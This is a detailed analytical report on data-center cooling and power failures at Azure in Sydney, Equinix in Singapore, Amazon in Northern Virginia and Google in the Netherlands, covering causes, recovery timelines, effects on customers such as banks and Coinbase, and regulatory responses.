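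Some customers in Sydney could not reach their data, even if most copies were intact, because every copy Azure kept was on a server that was either switched off or damaged. Customers who paid for another copy in a different data center were better protected, though not all of those copies took over as planned. The accounting firm PwC (2023) told users of one of its data services that they could not load files in Sydney because storage there had not failed over as expected.

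Microsoft described recovering data but did not say in its preliminary review whether it had lost any. Staff put faulty parts back to recover data "completely", which suggests that they expected to recover all of it. The 2018 outage in Texas also damaged storage servers, and Microsoft had to set up new ones, transfer customers' data to them and check it (Mackie, 2018, *Microsoft's Cloud Outage Postmortem*).

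Microsoft did not say when the damage in Sydney happened either. The first storage alerts came about an hour before the decision to shut down, so some components may have failed before that decision. An earlier shutdown might have saved them, but it would have guaranteed an outage while staff still had a chance of restarting the chillers.

### A quarter of a million databases

After the storage servers were back, a second problem delayed the recovery of Azure's SQL databases. Microsoft runs these on groups of servers it calls tenant rings, and one ring with more than 250,000 databases failed. Some of the databases were down, some were reachable only intermittently and some worked normally, so Microsoft had trouble working out which customers were still affected.

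Engineers tried to move databases to healthy servers, but had no well-tested tools for moving them out of a failing ring. Someone had to run scripts by hand for each move. Microsoft called this its "largest impediment" to restoring the service. Moving 250,000 databases one at a time, at a minute each, would take almost six months, though far fewer needed moving. All except two of the SQL servers had recovered by 20:29, but one cluster was still short of capacity more than three hours later.

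Microsoft had shut down the halls without first moving the databases elsewhere. Brent Ozar, who advises companies on databases, defends that policy because customers who can tolerate a day or two without a database save money by not paying for a copy in another data center. But he criticizes Microsoft for being unable to tell customers which databases were down, which they needed to know before deciding whether to start their own recovery plans. A reader commented that failover groups, which link a database to a copy in another region, had not switched over automatically, and that Microsoft admitted this in its final review. Customers could still switch them by hand. Google had had a similar problem with its Cloud SQL databases in London.

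Cosmos DB, another Azure database service, was also slow to recover. About half of its clusters in the region went down or ran badly, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Microsoft's slow outage recovery in Sydney due to insufficient staff on site*. The last recovered at 04:43 on 31 August, more than 16 hours after the chillers restarted.

### Recovery by stage

| Time (UTC) | Stage reached | Hours after the dip |
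|---|---|---|
| 12:12, 30 August | Chillers running again | 3.5 |
| 13:30 | Halls at normal temperatures | 4.8 |
| 15:10 | All equipment has power | 6.5 |
| by 18:47 | More than 75% of affected virtual machines back | 10.1 |
| by 20:03 | 99% of storage and of affected virtual machines back | 11.4 |
| 22:40 | Most services restored | 14.0 |
| 04:43, 31 August | Last Cosmos DB cluster back | 20.0 |
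| 06:40, 1 September | End of the outage as first reported | 46.0 |
| 20:00, 3 September | Full recovery, according to the final review | 107.3 |

Most news reports said the outage lasted 46 hours, counting from the voltage dip to 06:40 on 1 September. In its final review, Microsoft moved the start to 10:30 on 30 August, when services began to fail, and full recovery to the evening of 3 September, about 105 hours later. Neither figure describes what most customers experienced. The repair took 3 hours and 31 minutes, and restoration took another ten and a half hours, until 22:40. The remaining recovery took nearly four more days, mainly because some services depended on the parts of storage, SQL and Cosmos DB that recovered last.

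Customers' own systems came back later than Microsoft's percentages suggest. Elastic, which offers search software as a service, kept a running log of the outage, *Some hosts in Azure Australia East zone 3 are unreachable* (2023). When Microsoft reported that more than 75% of virtual machines were back, Elastic had only 30% of its affected machines. Two hours later it had 95%, and by 00:10 on 31 August it had all of them. Elastic had machines in all three of the region's zones, so it could move some services to the two healthy ones in the meantime. Global-Roam, which supplies software to the electricity industry, lost service at about 10:40. It found few options for recovery and waited for Microsoft. Most of its service was back by 22:24, with some gaps in its data.

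The Bank of Queensland and the budget airline Jetstar lost service completely, according to iTnews. The outage also affected ME Bank and the accounting software company MYOB, among other customers. AEMO, which operates Australia's main electricity market, declared a major incident for the applications it ran in the region. w.media's *Oracle Netsuite and Azure Sydney downtime* (2023) reported that Oracle's business software NetSuite went down in Sydney the same evening, possibly because of the same storm.

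The physical failure was confined to one data center, but it also caused problems in a second region, Australia Southeast. Azure Kubernetes Service, which manages customers' applications across many machines, was affected there because it depended on something in Sydney.

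## Singapore, October 2023: Valves closed by mistake at Equinix

On the afternoon of Saturday 14 October 2023, a contractor at an Equinix data center in Singapore sent the wrong signal, closing valves in the cooling system that should have stayed open. Some of the data halls overheated, and the computers of two banks, DBS and Citibank, shut down. Many of the banks' customers could not log in, pay or withdraw cash until the early hours of Sunday. The valves were in working order, unlike the cooling machines in London and Sydney, which had failed in extreme heat or after a voltage dip.

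The building belongs to Equinix, which rents out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers, a business known as colocation. w.media's *Major power outage at Equinix SG1 in Singapore* identifies it as SG3. According to ZDNET's *Equinix's data center system upgrade results in hours-long disruption at banks*, DBS, Singapore's largest bank, had arranged in 2017 to move its main data center into smaller Equinix premises that cost 75% less to run. Under colocation, Equinix had to keep the halls cool, and the banks had to keep their services running if the cooling failed.

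### What the buffer tanks do

A chilled-water buffer tank stores cold water and is connected to the pipes between the chillers and the data halls. The extra water steadies the temperature, so the chillers don't have to switch on and off with every small change in load. If the chillers stop, pumps can keep sending cold water from the tank to the halls until the chillers restart. A cubic metre of water that warms by 10 °C absorbs about 42 million joules, the heat a megawatt of servers gives off in 42 seconds. Keeping those servers cool through a ten-minute chiller restart therefore takes about 14 cubic metres.

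The effect of closing a tank's valves depends on the pipework, which Equinix has not described. In some designs, all the water passes through the tank on its way to the halls. Closing the valves then cuts off the cooling even if every chiller works, and the chillers soon stop too, because they switch themselves off when too little water flows. In other designs, the tank is on a side branch, and closing its valves removes only the reserve. The halls would then overheat only if something had also stopped the chillers, perhaps the upgrade under way that day. Equinix blamed the overheating on the valves alone, which fits the first design better.

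### A wrong command to working equipment

Equinix explained the failure in stages. It first mentioned only a technical issue that had raised temperatures, then added that the chilled-water system was at fault, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Equinix data center outage causes banking issues across Singapore*. By Monday it had told reporters that the trouble began during a planned system upgrade (Business Today, *DBS Citibank outage due to cooling system technical issue at data centre*, 2023). Its final explanation, quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Equinix blames Singapore outage on third party contractor*, was that a contractor had mistakenly sent a signal to close the buffer tank valves. Equinix did not say whether the contractor picked the wrong valves, chose the wrong moment, or set off the signal indirectly while changing something else.

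The valves would have closed in the same way if a saboteur had sent the signal. The Singapore failure therefore resembles an attack through a building's control system more closely than the London or Sydney failures do, although an attacker might also try to stop staff from reversing the command.

Staff first had to find out that the valves were the problem, and the upgrade was an obvious place to look. Nothing had broken, so the repair began with reopening the valves. If the chillers had also stopped, they would have needed several more minutes to restart, or longer if the water had become too hot, as it did in Sydney. A command that takes seconds to reverse can therefore leave a hall without cooling for an hour or more.

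Maruccia reports in *Two Singapore banks were unable to process transactions* that Kevin Reed, the chief information security officer of the backup company Acronis, said Equinix should have had redundant cooling. Equinix has not said how much it had. But spare chillers would not have helped if the closed valves lay between all of them and the halls, and Equinix's description suggests that one signal closed several valves. Either of two safeguards would be better: a control system that blocks any command to close the valves while the halls need the water, or a second water path that the same command cannot shut.

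### Fourteen hours or two days

The best timeline comes from Alvin Tan, a minister of state and board member of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. He gave it on 6 November 2023 in reply to questions from a dozen members of parliament, and Mondo Visione published the full text as *Oral Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On Banking Services Disruption* (2023).

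| Singapore time | Event | Time since the first failures |
|---|---|---|
| 14:54, 14 October | Customers' attempts to use the banks begin to fail | – |
| 17:30 | DBS reopens its branches, until 21:30 | 2 h 36 min |
| 19:05 | Citibank's services begin to return | 4 h 11 min |
| 20:21 | DBS's services begin to return | 5 h 27 min |
| 04:47, 15 October | End of the period for which officials counted failures | 13 h 53 min |

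The best estimate for the whole outage is just under 14 hours, and some services were back after four to six. Tan said that both banks had fully recovered in the early hours of 15 October, and that Sunday morning DBS told customers that everything was working. *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), from the digital ministry, MDDI, puts the disruption at more than 12 hours in a footnote. Some press reports said that the banking apps were wholly or partly unavailable for around two days, which the official record doesn't support. Those reports may have counted both calendar dates.

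In that time, up to 810,000 attempts to reach the two banks' digital platforms failed, and customers could not complete about 2.5 million payments and cash machine transactions, an average of 3,000 a minute. Both figures count attempts, and a customer whose card didn't work probably tried again, so the number of people affected must be smaller. Members of parliament had asked how many customers and businesses were affected and what the outage had cost them, but Tan gave no figure for either.

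Equinix confirmed that the mobile provider redONE was also affected. Users in the Philippines, Hong Kong and India complained of trouble with Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and the game Call of Duty at about the same time. The trade press linked those complaints to the overheated halls, but Equinix did not confirm the link.

### Why the backup sites did not rescue the banks

MAS requires every bank to have a backup data center and to test regularly that it can restore critical systems within four hours. Both banks began switching to their backup data centers as soon as their systems shut down, but neither could fully recover there. DBS had a network misconfiguration, meaning a wrong setting for how computers reach one another. Citibank had what Tan called connectivity issues. With such faults, the servers at a backup site may be running normally while customers, or other systems that the servers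 need, cannot reach them.

The banks had rehearsed the switch every year without finding either fault, and Tan didn't explain why the rehearsals missed them. A rehearsal may be easier than a real emergency because staff can prepare for it, move systems in a convenient order, and leave the main site running. A backup system that still relies on something at the main site will then pass the test but fail when the main site is down. Somebody may also have changed a setting after the last rehearsal, in which case even a realistic test would have come too early to catch the problem.

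In London, the two hospital data centers backed each other up, but the same heatwave overheated both on the same afternoon. Nobody reported any physical trouble, such as a loss of power or cooling, at the banks' backup sites, but they still could not take over. A saboteur may therefore be able to stop a service by damaging only one of its sites.

It is harder to judge how often failover goes wrong. It failed at two banks on the same afternoon because of different faults, which suggests that such failures are common. In London, nearly a third of the affected Google databases that should have switched zones did not. But Equinix customers whose backups worked had no reason to announce it, and when ZDNET asked Equinix how many organizations the failure had affected, its reply did not include a number.

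*Disruptions to critical services highlight urgent need to dig deep*, a commentary published by Nanyang Technological University, faulted Equinix for having no robust plan to activate backup servers quickly. In colocation, however, customers are normally responsible for their own backup servers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) took that view too. *Monetary Authority Of Singapore' Response To Media Queries* (2023), issued five days after the outage, explained that MAS does not oversee data centers and expects banks to write MAS's availability requirements into their data center contracts.

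The outage also exposed a weakness in MAS's advice that the public carry some cash and have an account with a second payment provider. Many customers switched to another provider that afternoon. But somebody who banked with DBS and kept a Citibank card in reserve would have lost both, because the two banks' systems were in the same building, which few customers could have known.

### What nobody has disclosed

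Equinix did not publish hall temperatures, the number of halls that overheated, or when the valves closed and reopened. Tan said only that the temperature rose above the "optimal operating range" and that this caused the banks' systems to shut down. That sounds like an automatic protective shutdown, but staff may have switched some machines off by hand.

The repair time is unknown. Cooling must have failed before 14:54, and Equinix said on Monday 16 October that it had fixed the problem. The banks' recovery times don't narrow this down, because officials never said whether services came back at the backup sites or in the Equinix building once it had cooled. When DBS's services returned at 20:21, the halls could still have been hot if the bank was using its backup site, but if it was using the Equinix building, cooling must have been working well before then, since servers take time to restart.

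Damage to hardware is just as uncertain, since neither the banks nor the government mentioned any. If the banks had lost their main storage, as St Thomas' Hospital did, they probably couldn't have rebuilt it in the same place within 14 hours. But a bank running from its backup site could have served customers without further delay even if its servers at Equinix were damaged. The Singapore outage is good evidence of how a wrong command can disrupt millions of transactions, but very weak evidence of how quickly a hall overheats or how much equipment the heat destroys.

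### The restrictions on DBS

Both banks broke the four-hour recovery rule and a second rule that limits unplanned downtime in any critical system to four hours in any 12 months. Citibank's services only began to return 11 minutes after the four hours were up. MAS ordered both banks to investigate, fix the causes and send it regular reports on the availability of their critical systems.

MAS was much harder on DBS, which had five disruptions in eight months, this being the fourth. Ravi Menon, then head of MAS, called the frequency of the outages and the slow recoveries "unacceptable" in an interview quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore bars DBS acquisitions for 6 months after outages* (2023). On 1 November, MAS barred DBS for six months from acquiring new businesses and from changing its IT systems, except for security, regulatory compliance and risk management. It also told DBS not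 to close branches or remove cash machines until MAS was satisfied with its progress, so that customers would have an alternative if the apps failed again. The full order is in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS Issues 6-Month Pause on DBS Bank* (2023).

MAS had imposed a capital penalty on DBS in May, after two earlier failures, though news reports sometimes list it among the consequences of the October outage. The penalty required DBS to multiply its risk-weighted assets for operational risk by 1.8, which brought the total extra capital it had to hold to about S$1.6 billion. In November MAS kept the penalty in place. The extra capital was a much heavier burden than a fine, since MAS could then fine a bank at most S$100,000 for breaking its technology rules.

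DBS (2023) apologised, cut senior managers' pay, and set aside S$80 million to make its systems more resilient. It promised to restore balance enquiries and payments on at least one digital channel within three hours of a disruption, and within two hours by late 2025. It also promised to keep complete outages of each service to an average of 1.5 hours a month over any three months. That would allow 4.5 hours in three months, more than MAS allows a critical system in a year, though DBS said it would meet MAS's limits as well.

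According to Ang's *DBS may resume non-essential banking activities but higher capital buffer stays* (2024), MAS let the six-month pause end on 30 April 2024 but kept the capital requirement. Two days later, DBS's services failed again, and MAS said it would make sure the bank found the root cause (Singapore Law Watch, *MAS to ensure DBS identifies root cause of recent disruptions*).

### New rules for data centers

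All of these measures applied to the banks, although the outage had started in a building that MAS did not regulate. On the day Tan spoke, the communications ministry told parliament that it was considering regulating data centers themselves, in proportion to the risk (MCI (2023)). The first result was a set of voluntary guidelines, published in February 2025 by the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media. The *Advisory Guidelines for resilience and security of Cloud Services and Data Centres* draw on lessons from past incidents, and the trade publication FutureCIO names the Equinix outage as one of the disruptions behind the move towards a law.

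Parliament passed that law, the Digital Infrastructure Bill, on 7 October 2026. When the ministry introduced the bill in September, it cited the Equinix outage as one of three incidents that showed the growing risk. The second was a power surge in February 2023 that tripped the cooling at a data center and interrupted cloud services. This was evidently the Azure failure that happened six months before the one in Sydney. The third was a data center fire in September 2024.

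The law covers data centers that serve outside customers and are designed to supply at least 10 megawatts to computing equipment, as well as cloud providers that earn at least S$100 million a year from users in Singapore. Both will need a licence, plans for continuing and recovering their services, and physical security and cybersecurity measures, and they must report serious disruptions to IMDA. About two thirds of Singapore's 70 data centers meet the thresholds, and fines can reach S$1 million or 10% of a company's turnover in Singapore, according to *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (Lee, 2026). The detailed requirements are still to come, so it isn't clear whether they will include safeguards against a mistaken command to a valve.

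Until this law, Singapore treated accidents and attacks on data centers differently. According to MDDI's *Public Consultation on Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026), amendments to the Cybersecurity Act in 2024 had set requirements for cyber risks at major data centers, but no law covered their resilience more broadly. A hacker closing the valves would have been a cybersecurity incident under the act, but a contractor closing them by mistake presumably would not. The new law covers cooling failures whatever their cause, and operators will report both kinds of incident mainly to IMDA. That should help when nobody yet knows whether a signal was a mistake or an attack.

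Yip Hon Weng, one of the members who had questioned Tan in 2023, wanted the rules to go further. He argued in the debate on the bill that providers which depend on the same critical systems should have to prove they can recover together, and he proposed shared recovery tests (CNA, *Yip Hon Weng on Digital Infrastructure Bill*, 2026). DBS and Citibank had each tested their own recovery every year, but Tan's account mentions no joint test for an outage at the data center they shared.

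## Northern Virginia, May 2026: Chillers fail at an Amazon data center

On the evening of 7 May 2026, several chillers failed together at an Amazon data center in Northern Virginia. A data hall overheated, its servers shut down, and Amazon took 21 and a half hours to restore the cooling to its earlier level. Repairing the cooling took longer than restoring services, unlike in the earlier failures at Google in London and Microsoft in Sydney. Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange that rents servers at the Amazon data center, could not trade for about eight hours.

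The data center belongs to use1-az4, one of six availability zones in Amazon's US-EAST-1 region, according to ITPro's *The AWS outage explained*. Amazon's own account consists of short status notices, which Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) copies in full. Times here are local; Amazon's notices use Pacific time, which is three hours behind. The trouble began at 19:20.

### What failed

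Amazon reported a "thermal event" in a single data center and work to restore its cooling systems, but never mentioned chillers. That detail comes from Coinbase, whose chief executive, Brian Armstrong, wrote that a room had overheated "when multiple chillers failed", as quoted in Payment Expert's *Coinbase’s AWS outage raises uncomfortable infrastructure questions* (2026). Coinbase's *A postmortem of our May 7, 2026 outage* (2026) repeats this and adds that the chillers failed simultaneously and served one data hall. Coinbase had worked with Amazon's engineers through the night and probably heard it from them.

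Several chillers stopped at the same moment, which suggests a common cause, such as a power disturbance or a control fault, but Amazon has not named one. The Next Web's *AWS was hit by overheating in northern Virginia, knocking Coinbase offline* noted that Amazon had not said whether equipment or outdoor conditions were to blame.

The data center overheated before the servers lost power. On the morning of 8 May, Amazon explained that the servers had gone through an automatic protective shutdown, and it reported no fault in the grid supply or the backup power. Network World's *AWS hit by US-East-1 outage after data center thermal event* (2026) reported a power outage because Amazon had attributed the failed machines to a "loss of power".

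Nobody has published how long the hall took to overheat. Coinbase says the chillers failed at 19:20, but Amazon says customers' machines began failing that same minute, and a hall takes at least a few minutes to overheat. Coinbase may have taken the time from Amazon's notices. The servers went off at different times, and Coinbase lost three important machines in the building only at 21:29, more than two hours after the first failures.

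### Why the servers had to wait

Amazon could not switch all the servers back on until it could remove their heat. Suppose the servers in a hall give off 4 megawatts of heat and each working chiller removes 1 megawatt. With two chillers running, at most half the servers can stay on, and fewer at first, while the racks and walls are still hot. If staff switched on three quarters of the servers, the chillers would fail to remove 1 megawatt of the heat. If the hall warms by 2 °C a minute with all the servers on and no cooling, it would now warm by 0.5 °C a minute. After 20 minutes it would be 10 °C hotter, and the servers might shut down again.

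Amazon therefore brought racks back in phases as it added cooling. It restored power to some of the equipment at 00:12, less than five hours after the incident began, and those machines kept running. Restoring the rest of the cooling took another 16 and a half hours.

| Local time | What Amazon told customers |
|---|---|
| 20:25, 7 May | It is investigating failures in one zone |
| 23:06 | Cooling is returning more slowly than expected |
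| 01:11, 8 May | More cooling is running and some racks are back |
| 04:32 | The work is taking longer than expected, with no estimate for full recovery |
| 06:54 | Full recovery should take "several hours" |
| 15:29 | Progress is slower than expected, and recovery is still "several hours" away |
| 19:00 | More machines are working, but recovery will still take "several hours" |
| 23:04 | The incident is closed, with a small number of machines and disks still down |

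Amazon closed the incident 16 hours after it first forecast a repair time of "several hours". Its engineers misjudged the repair time even though they could inspect the equipment, so an outsider's estimate of how long an attack would leave a hall without cooling needs very wide margins of error.

Cooling returned to its earlier level at 16:50 on 8 May, and Amazon closed the incident 6 hours and 14 minutes later. Most of the affected machines were working by then, so restoring them after the cooling returned took at most that long, compared with about 14 hours at Google in London. This comparison makes Amazon's recovery look slightly faster than it was, because Amazon had already restarted some racks during the repair. Amazon also did not say how many machines it had to recover.

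The reason the repair took 21 and a half hours is unknown. Even the troubled restart in Sydney took only three and a half. The longer time suggests broken parts, a hard-to-find fault, or a need to bring in temporary equipment. Amazon wrote of steps to "supply additional cooling capacity", which could mean temporary chillers or a restart of the old ones.

A control fault can also delay a repair without breaking any cooling equipment. The Stack (2026) describes a 2019 Amazon outage in Tokyo, when a software bug knocked out the cooling control system. The cooling should then have run at full power by default, but in one data center it shut down. An emergency mode for blowing out hot air also failed. Engineers had to check the equipment by hand and set it to maximum cooling. Some of the PLCs running the air handling units had stopped responding and needed a reset.

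Those details are public because Amazon wrote a summary of the Tokyo outage. AWS promises such a summary after a total power failure, or after an outage that broadly affects customers and hits a significant share of a service's equipment. Coinbase expected an "official retrospective" on the Virginia outage, according to CRN's *AWS Confirms Data Center Outage Caused By ‘Thermal Event’*, but as of July 2026 the newest summary on Amazon's list was from October 2025. One overheated data center in a region with six zones may not have met Amazon's threshold.

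### Whether the heat destroyed hardware

Some accounts of the outage say it damaged equipment. SingleStore's *AWS Outage May 2026* (2026), for instance, says the loss of power "physically damaged" EC2 instances and EBS volumes. These are Amazon's names for virtual machines and virtual disks, which can stop working when the equipment beneath them fails but can't be physically damaged. SingleStore gives no source for the claim, and it sells a service for recovering databases in another region. Its account also gives two starting times for the overheating, 35 minutes apart.

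The claim may have come from Amazon's wording. In an early notice, Amazon wrote that the loss of power had affected the hardware, which could simply mean that the hardware was off. IsDown's *Increased Error Rate and Latency* (2026), a second copy of the notices, uses the phrase "impacted hardware" in the same place. *AWS says data center overheating in North Virginia disrupts services; Coinbase impacted* (Dey and Abraham, 2026), a Reuters report, kept close to this wording and did not mention damage. Amazon was more explicit that March, when it reported "structural damage" from the drone strikes on its Gulf sites.

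Servers shut down to prevent damage, and most of the affected virtual machines and disks worked again once the cooling was back. A few were still down when Amazon closed the incident nearly 28 hours after it began. This recovery is hard to reconcile with large-scale destruction of hardware. A few drives or power supplies quite likely failed, as in Sydney, but the last machines in Virginia may also have stayed down because an abrupt loss of power left their data half written. Amazon advised customers who needed their data quickly to restore it from saved copies, which would have made sense whether the cause was failed hardware or half-written data.

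### How Coinbase lost its majority

Coinbase's exchange relies on a matching engine, a program that pairs buy orders with sell orders. The engine runs on five servers, called nodes, that each keep the same record of orders. The nodes use a method called Raft, in which a change takes effect only after more than half of them have accepted it, so the engine keeps working if two nodes fail.

At 21:29 Coinbase lost three of the five nodes running its matching engine. The remaining two still worked, but they could not detect whether the other three had stopped or were merely unreachable and still accepting orders. The matching engine stopped because letting a minority of nodes continue could have left the exchange with two contradictory records of who had bought what.

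Coinbase had deliberately put all five nodes close together in one building. If it had split them two, two and one across three zones, losing any one zone would have left at least three nodes. But each order would then have had to wait for a reply from another zone. *Reliability fail*, an issue of the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, puts Amazon's zones 10 to 30 miles apart. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip between zones 30 miles apart takes about half a millisecond. A round trip over 100 metres of cable inside a building takes about a thousandth of a millisecond. Network equipment adds to both times, but the difference is large enough to matter to firms that trade at high speed.

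Gergely accepts that argument but criticises Coinbase for having no automatic way to restart the engine in another zone. After a three-hour outage in October 2025, also caused by a fault at Amazon, Coinbase had said it would review how it spread its systems across regions. A standby that copies the record a moment late need not slow down trading, though after a failure the exchange might have to sort out the last few orders by hand.

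No standby could take over, and the matching engine was written to start only if it could find all five nodes on the network, which was now impossible. Engineers changed the code during the outage, created new nodes away from the failed equipment, and had a majority again at 00:06.

### Messages that could not get through

The exchange did not reopen until 03:49, mainly because of a different failure. Coinbase's programs exchange information through Kafka, a messaging system that Amazon runs for Coinbase. Kafka sorts messages into partitions and keeps copies of each partition on several servers. One copy, the leader, accepts new messages. If its server fails, another copy should become the leader automatically.

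According to Coinbase, a defect in Amazon's management software prevented this. Two groups of Kafka servers got stuck while repairing themselves and accepted no new messages. The program that calculates fees then stopped working, and without fees Coinbase could not quote prices to its customers. At 03:00, staff working with Amazon's engineers moved partitions to healthy servers by hand.

InfoQ's *Coinbase Postmortem Reveals How a Localized AWS Failure Triggered a Multi-Hour Trading* (2026) calls the matching engine's design the most significant cause of the delay, but the times Coinbase published suggest that the messaging failure contributed more.

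| Local time | Length | What kept the exchange closed |
|---|---|---|
| 19:48 to 21:29 | 1 h 41 min | not stated, but probably the messaging failure |
| 21:29 to 00:06 | 2 h 37 min | the matching engine had no majority |
| 00:06 to 03:49 | 3 h 43 min | largely the messaging failure, according to Coinbase |

The matching engine lacked a majority of its five nodes for only about a third of the eight hours. Even if Coinbase had spread those nodes over three zones, the messaging failure would have kept customers from trading for much of the night. Fixing the messaging failure earlier would not have prevented the outage either, because the matching engine would still have stopped at 21:29.

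One of Coinbase's Kafka groups ran in only two zones, which slowed its recovery, but the defect affected groups spread over three zones in the same way. A customer could therefore follow Amazon's advice to use several zones and still lose the service. The defect may also explain why, on the first day, Coinbase reported failures in multiple zones while Amazon insisted that only one was affected. The overheating was confined to one data center, but the messaging failure could look like trouble in several zones. Amazon acknowledged timeouts in its Kafka service and attributed them to the affected zone, without mentioning a defect.

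Reports of the length of Coinbase's outage range from more than five hours to nearly ten. Quartz, using Bloomberg's timing, reports close to seven hours. Gergely's figure of nearly ten hours fits the return of trading on the website and app at 05:30. Coinbase's figure of roughly eight hours matches the time from the halt in trading to the reopening of the exchange. The first message on Coinbase's status page, preserved in Pingoru's *Coinbase incident* (2026), appeared 68 minutes after the halt.

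Gergely estimates that the outage interrupted about $7 billion of financial activity. The yearly volume he cites, $5.2 trillion, averages about $4.7 billion per eight hours. Some customers presumably made the same trades later or on another exchange, so neither figure measures a loss.

Coinbase cleared its last backlog of messages at 14:00 on 8 May, nearly three hours before Amazon fully restored cooling. Coinbase has promised to improve its matching engine's standby in another zone and to regularly practise switching between zones on live systems. The Singapore banks had practised every year and still failed to switch, but regular exercises on a live exchange should at least expose a basic problem such as needing all five nodes to start.

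### Customers who moved

Other companies with machines in the same zone had much less disruption. MongoDB, which runs databases for other businesses, reported in *AWS Availability Zone use1-az4 in US-EAST-1 Region is Impaired* (2026) that its software was repairing affected nodes and creating new ones in healthy zones. It warned of possible delays when customers changed the size or settings of their databases, but reported no general outage. ScyllaDB (2026), another database company, was replacing a small number of nodes by 00:23 and had seen no data loss or effect on customers. Turso reported in *Some databases affected by the US-EAST-1 outage* (2026) that it had moved the affected databases to new machines, and it closed the incident at 02:30. Camunda, which runs a service for automating business processes, reported in *C8 SaaS AWS region US-EAST-1* (2026) that most customers' work was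 back to normal by 03:06, almost 14 hours before the cooling returned to normal.

The companies wrote these reports themselves and have a commercial interest in sounding calm. Their task was also easier than Coinbase's, because an ordinary database can usually tolerate the extra half millisecond between zones. Still, the reports show how much the effect of a failed hall depends on what customers have arranged beforehand. An attacker who disabled the same chillers would have halted Coinbase for most of the night but barely disturbed ScyllaDB.

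Customers without such arrangements had to wait or rebuild. Network World reported that KoboToolbox, which aid organisations use to collect data, lost its global service at 20:32, while its European service kept running. The betting company FanDuel went down during a basketball playoff game, and users could not cash out their live bets. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS us-east-1 outage impacting Cloud NGFW Services* (2026), an incident notice for a firewall service, repeated Amazon's updates and stayed open until 22:38 on 8 May. CME, which runs the world's largest derivatives market, had trouble with a trading platform at the same time but mentioned only "essential maintenance". The Next Web could not establish a link between CME's trouble and the Amazon outage. CME had suffered one of its longest outages in years the previous November, after a cooling failure at a data center near Chicago.

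Even customers who could move to another zone faced possible delays. Amazon warned on the first evening that new machines might take longer than usual to start, although only one data center had failed and the other five zones were healthy.

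## The Netherlands, July 2026: A voltage dip cuts power and cooling at a Google site

At 01:24 on 16 July 2026, the grid voltage at a data center in the Netherlands dropped for three milliseconds. One row of servers lost power, and the cooling stopped. Two hours later the data hall had reached 44 °C, and Google began shutting down the machines that had not already shut themselves down.

Google Cloud (2026) traced this failure step by step in a final report on 25 July, whereas Amazon has not explained what stopped its chillers in Virginia. Google dates the outage to 15 July because it uses Californian time, nine hours behind the Netherlands. This section uses Dutch time.

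The data center hosts part of europe-west4-a, a zone in Google's Dutch region, but it belongs to another company, which Google did not name. w.media's *Electrical fault knocked out Google Cloud’s Netherlands zone* (2026) notes that Google has its own data center at Eemshaven and that the location of the failed one is unclear. The article also describes the whole region as going dark, which is an exaggeration. Google listed only three services, all of which run on specialised equipment:

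- VMware Engine gives each customer a "private cloud", a group of servers running VMware's software for virtual machines.
- Bare Metal Solution rents out whole physical servers, including database servers.
- NetApp Volumes stores customers' files on NetApp equipment.

Twenty VMware Engine customers, with 24 private clouds between them, and nine Bare Metal Solution customers lost service. Google gave no number for NetApp Volumes customers. The outage was small, but Google published a hall temperature, which it had not done after the London heatwave.

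### How one row lost both supplies

The electrical fault was upstream of both utility feeds, so the voltage dipped on both at once and the breakers on both tripped. The site then had to switch to its diesel rotary UPS units, each of which combines a flywheel, a generator and a diesel engine. The unit on side B took over without interruption, but the unit on side A did not, because some of its electrical components failed.

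Three rows of servers that had been drawing power from side A now had to run on side B alone. Two switched over. In the third, the extra load tripped an overload breaker, and the row lost both supplies. Google logged all this at 01:37, thirteen minutes after the dip, and did not explain the delay.

Google blames the overload on a "load deployment discrepancy", which probably means that the row's equipment drew more power than planned. *Three milliseconds and 44 degrees*, a blog post by the hosting company Everywan, calls this a classic mistake, in which each supply can carry half of the load but not all of it. Suppose a row draws 20 kilowatts, 10 from each side, and each side's breaker trips above 15. The load on both breakers can look safe for years, but when one side fails, the other has to carry all 20 kilowatts and trips within minutes. Either side can back up the other only if the row's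 total stays below 15 kilowatts, so each side should normally carry less than 7.5.

To restore power to the row, staff only had to confirm that the electrical fault was isolated and then reset the breakers. At 06:46 the data center's owner told Google that power was back. Staff connected a spare unit in place of the backup unit on side A, and they were still repairing the original when Google published its final report nine days later.

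If the cooling had kept working, the outage would probably have stayed within that one row.

### How a controller stopped working chillers

The cooling failure began when the chillers' controller went offline during the disturbance and the pumps that circulate the chilled water stopped. The pumps stayed off because the controller was not running to signal them to restart. The chillers still had electricity, but they shut down because no water was flowing through them. Microsoft's pumps in Sydney had also failed to get a signal to run after a voltage dip. Google reported no damage to any pump or chiller.

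The dip lasted three milliseconds, and according to Lin and colleagues, a typical chiller's controls can tolerate five. The dip alone may therefore not have been enough to stop the controller. A more likely cause is the longer interruption after the breakers tripped, while the site was switching to its backup units. Google did not say how long the controller had no power, or where its power normally came from.

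Everywan suggests that controllers often have no backup supply because they use only a few hundred watts and planners overlook them. This fits the staff's next step, which was to connect a portable UPS to the chiller controllers to keep them from losing power again. But the controller may instead have depended on side A's backup unit, which failed. In that case, the broken unit contributed to both the power failure and the cooling failure.

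The site had a second source of cooling, but construction work had put it out of service, and the operator knew this. The hall therefore had no spare cooling that night, and probably none for as long as the work lasted. An attacker who knew about the work could choose to strike during that period, whereas an accident would happen then only by chance.

### Two hours to 44 °C

| Local time | Event | Time since the dip |
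|---|---|---|
| 01:24 | Pumps stop, and the chillers shut down for lack of water flow | – |
| 01:32 | First high-temperature alert from the NetApp equipment | 8 min |
| 02:05 | Network switches pass 60 °C | 41 min |
| 02:09 | VMware Engine customers begin to lose their connections | 45 min |
| 02:32 | All six NetApp Volumes storage clusters have shut down | 1 h 8 min |
| 03:29 | The hall reaches 44 °C, above the safe limit for the machines | 2 h 5 min |
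| 03:37 | Four storage units and the first Bare Metal server shut down | 2 h 13 min |
| 04:00 | Engineers begin shutting down VMware Engine | 2 h 36 min |
| 04:55 | Everything the engineers can reach is off | 3 h 31 min |
| 05:43 | Temperatures are falling | 4 h 19 min |
| 06:05 | Cooling is fully restored | 4 h 41 min |

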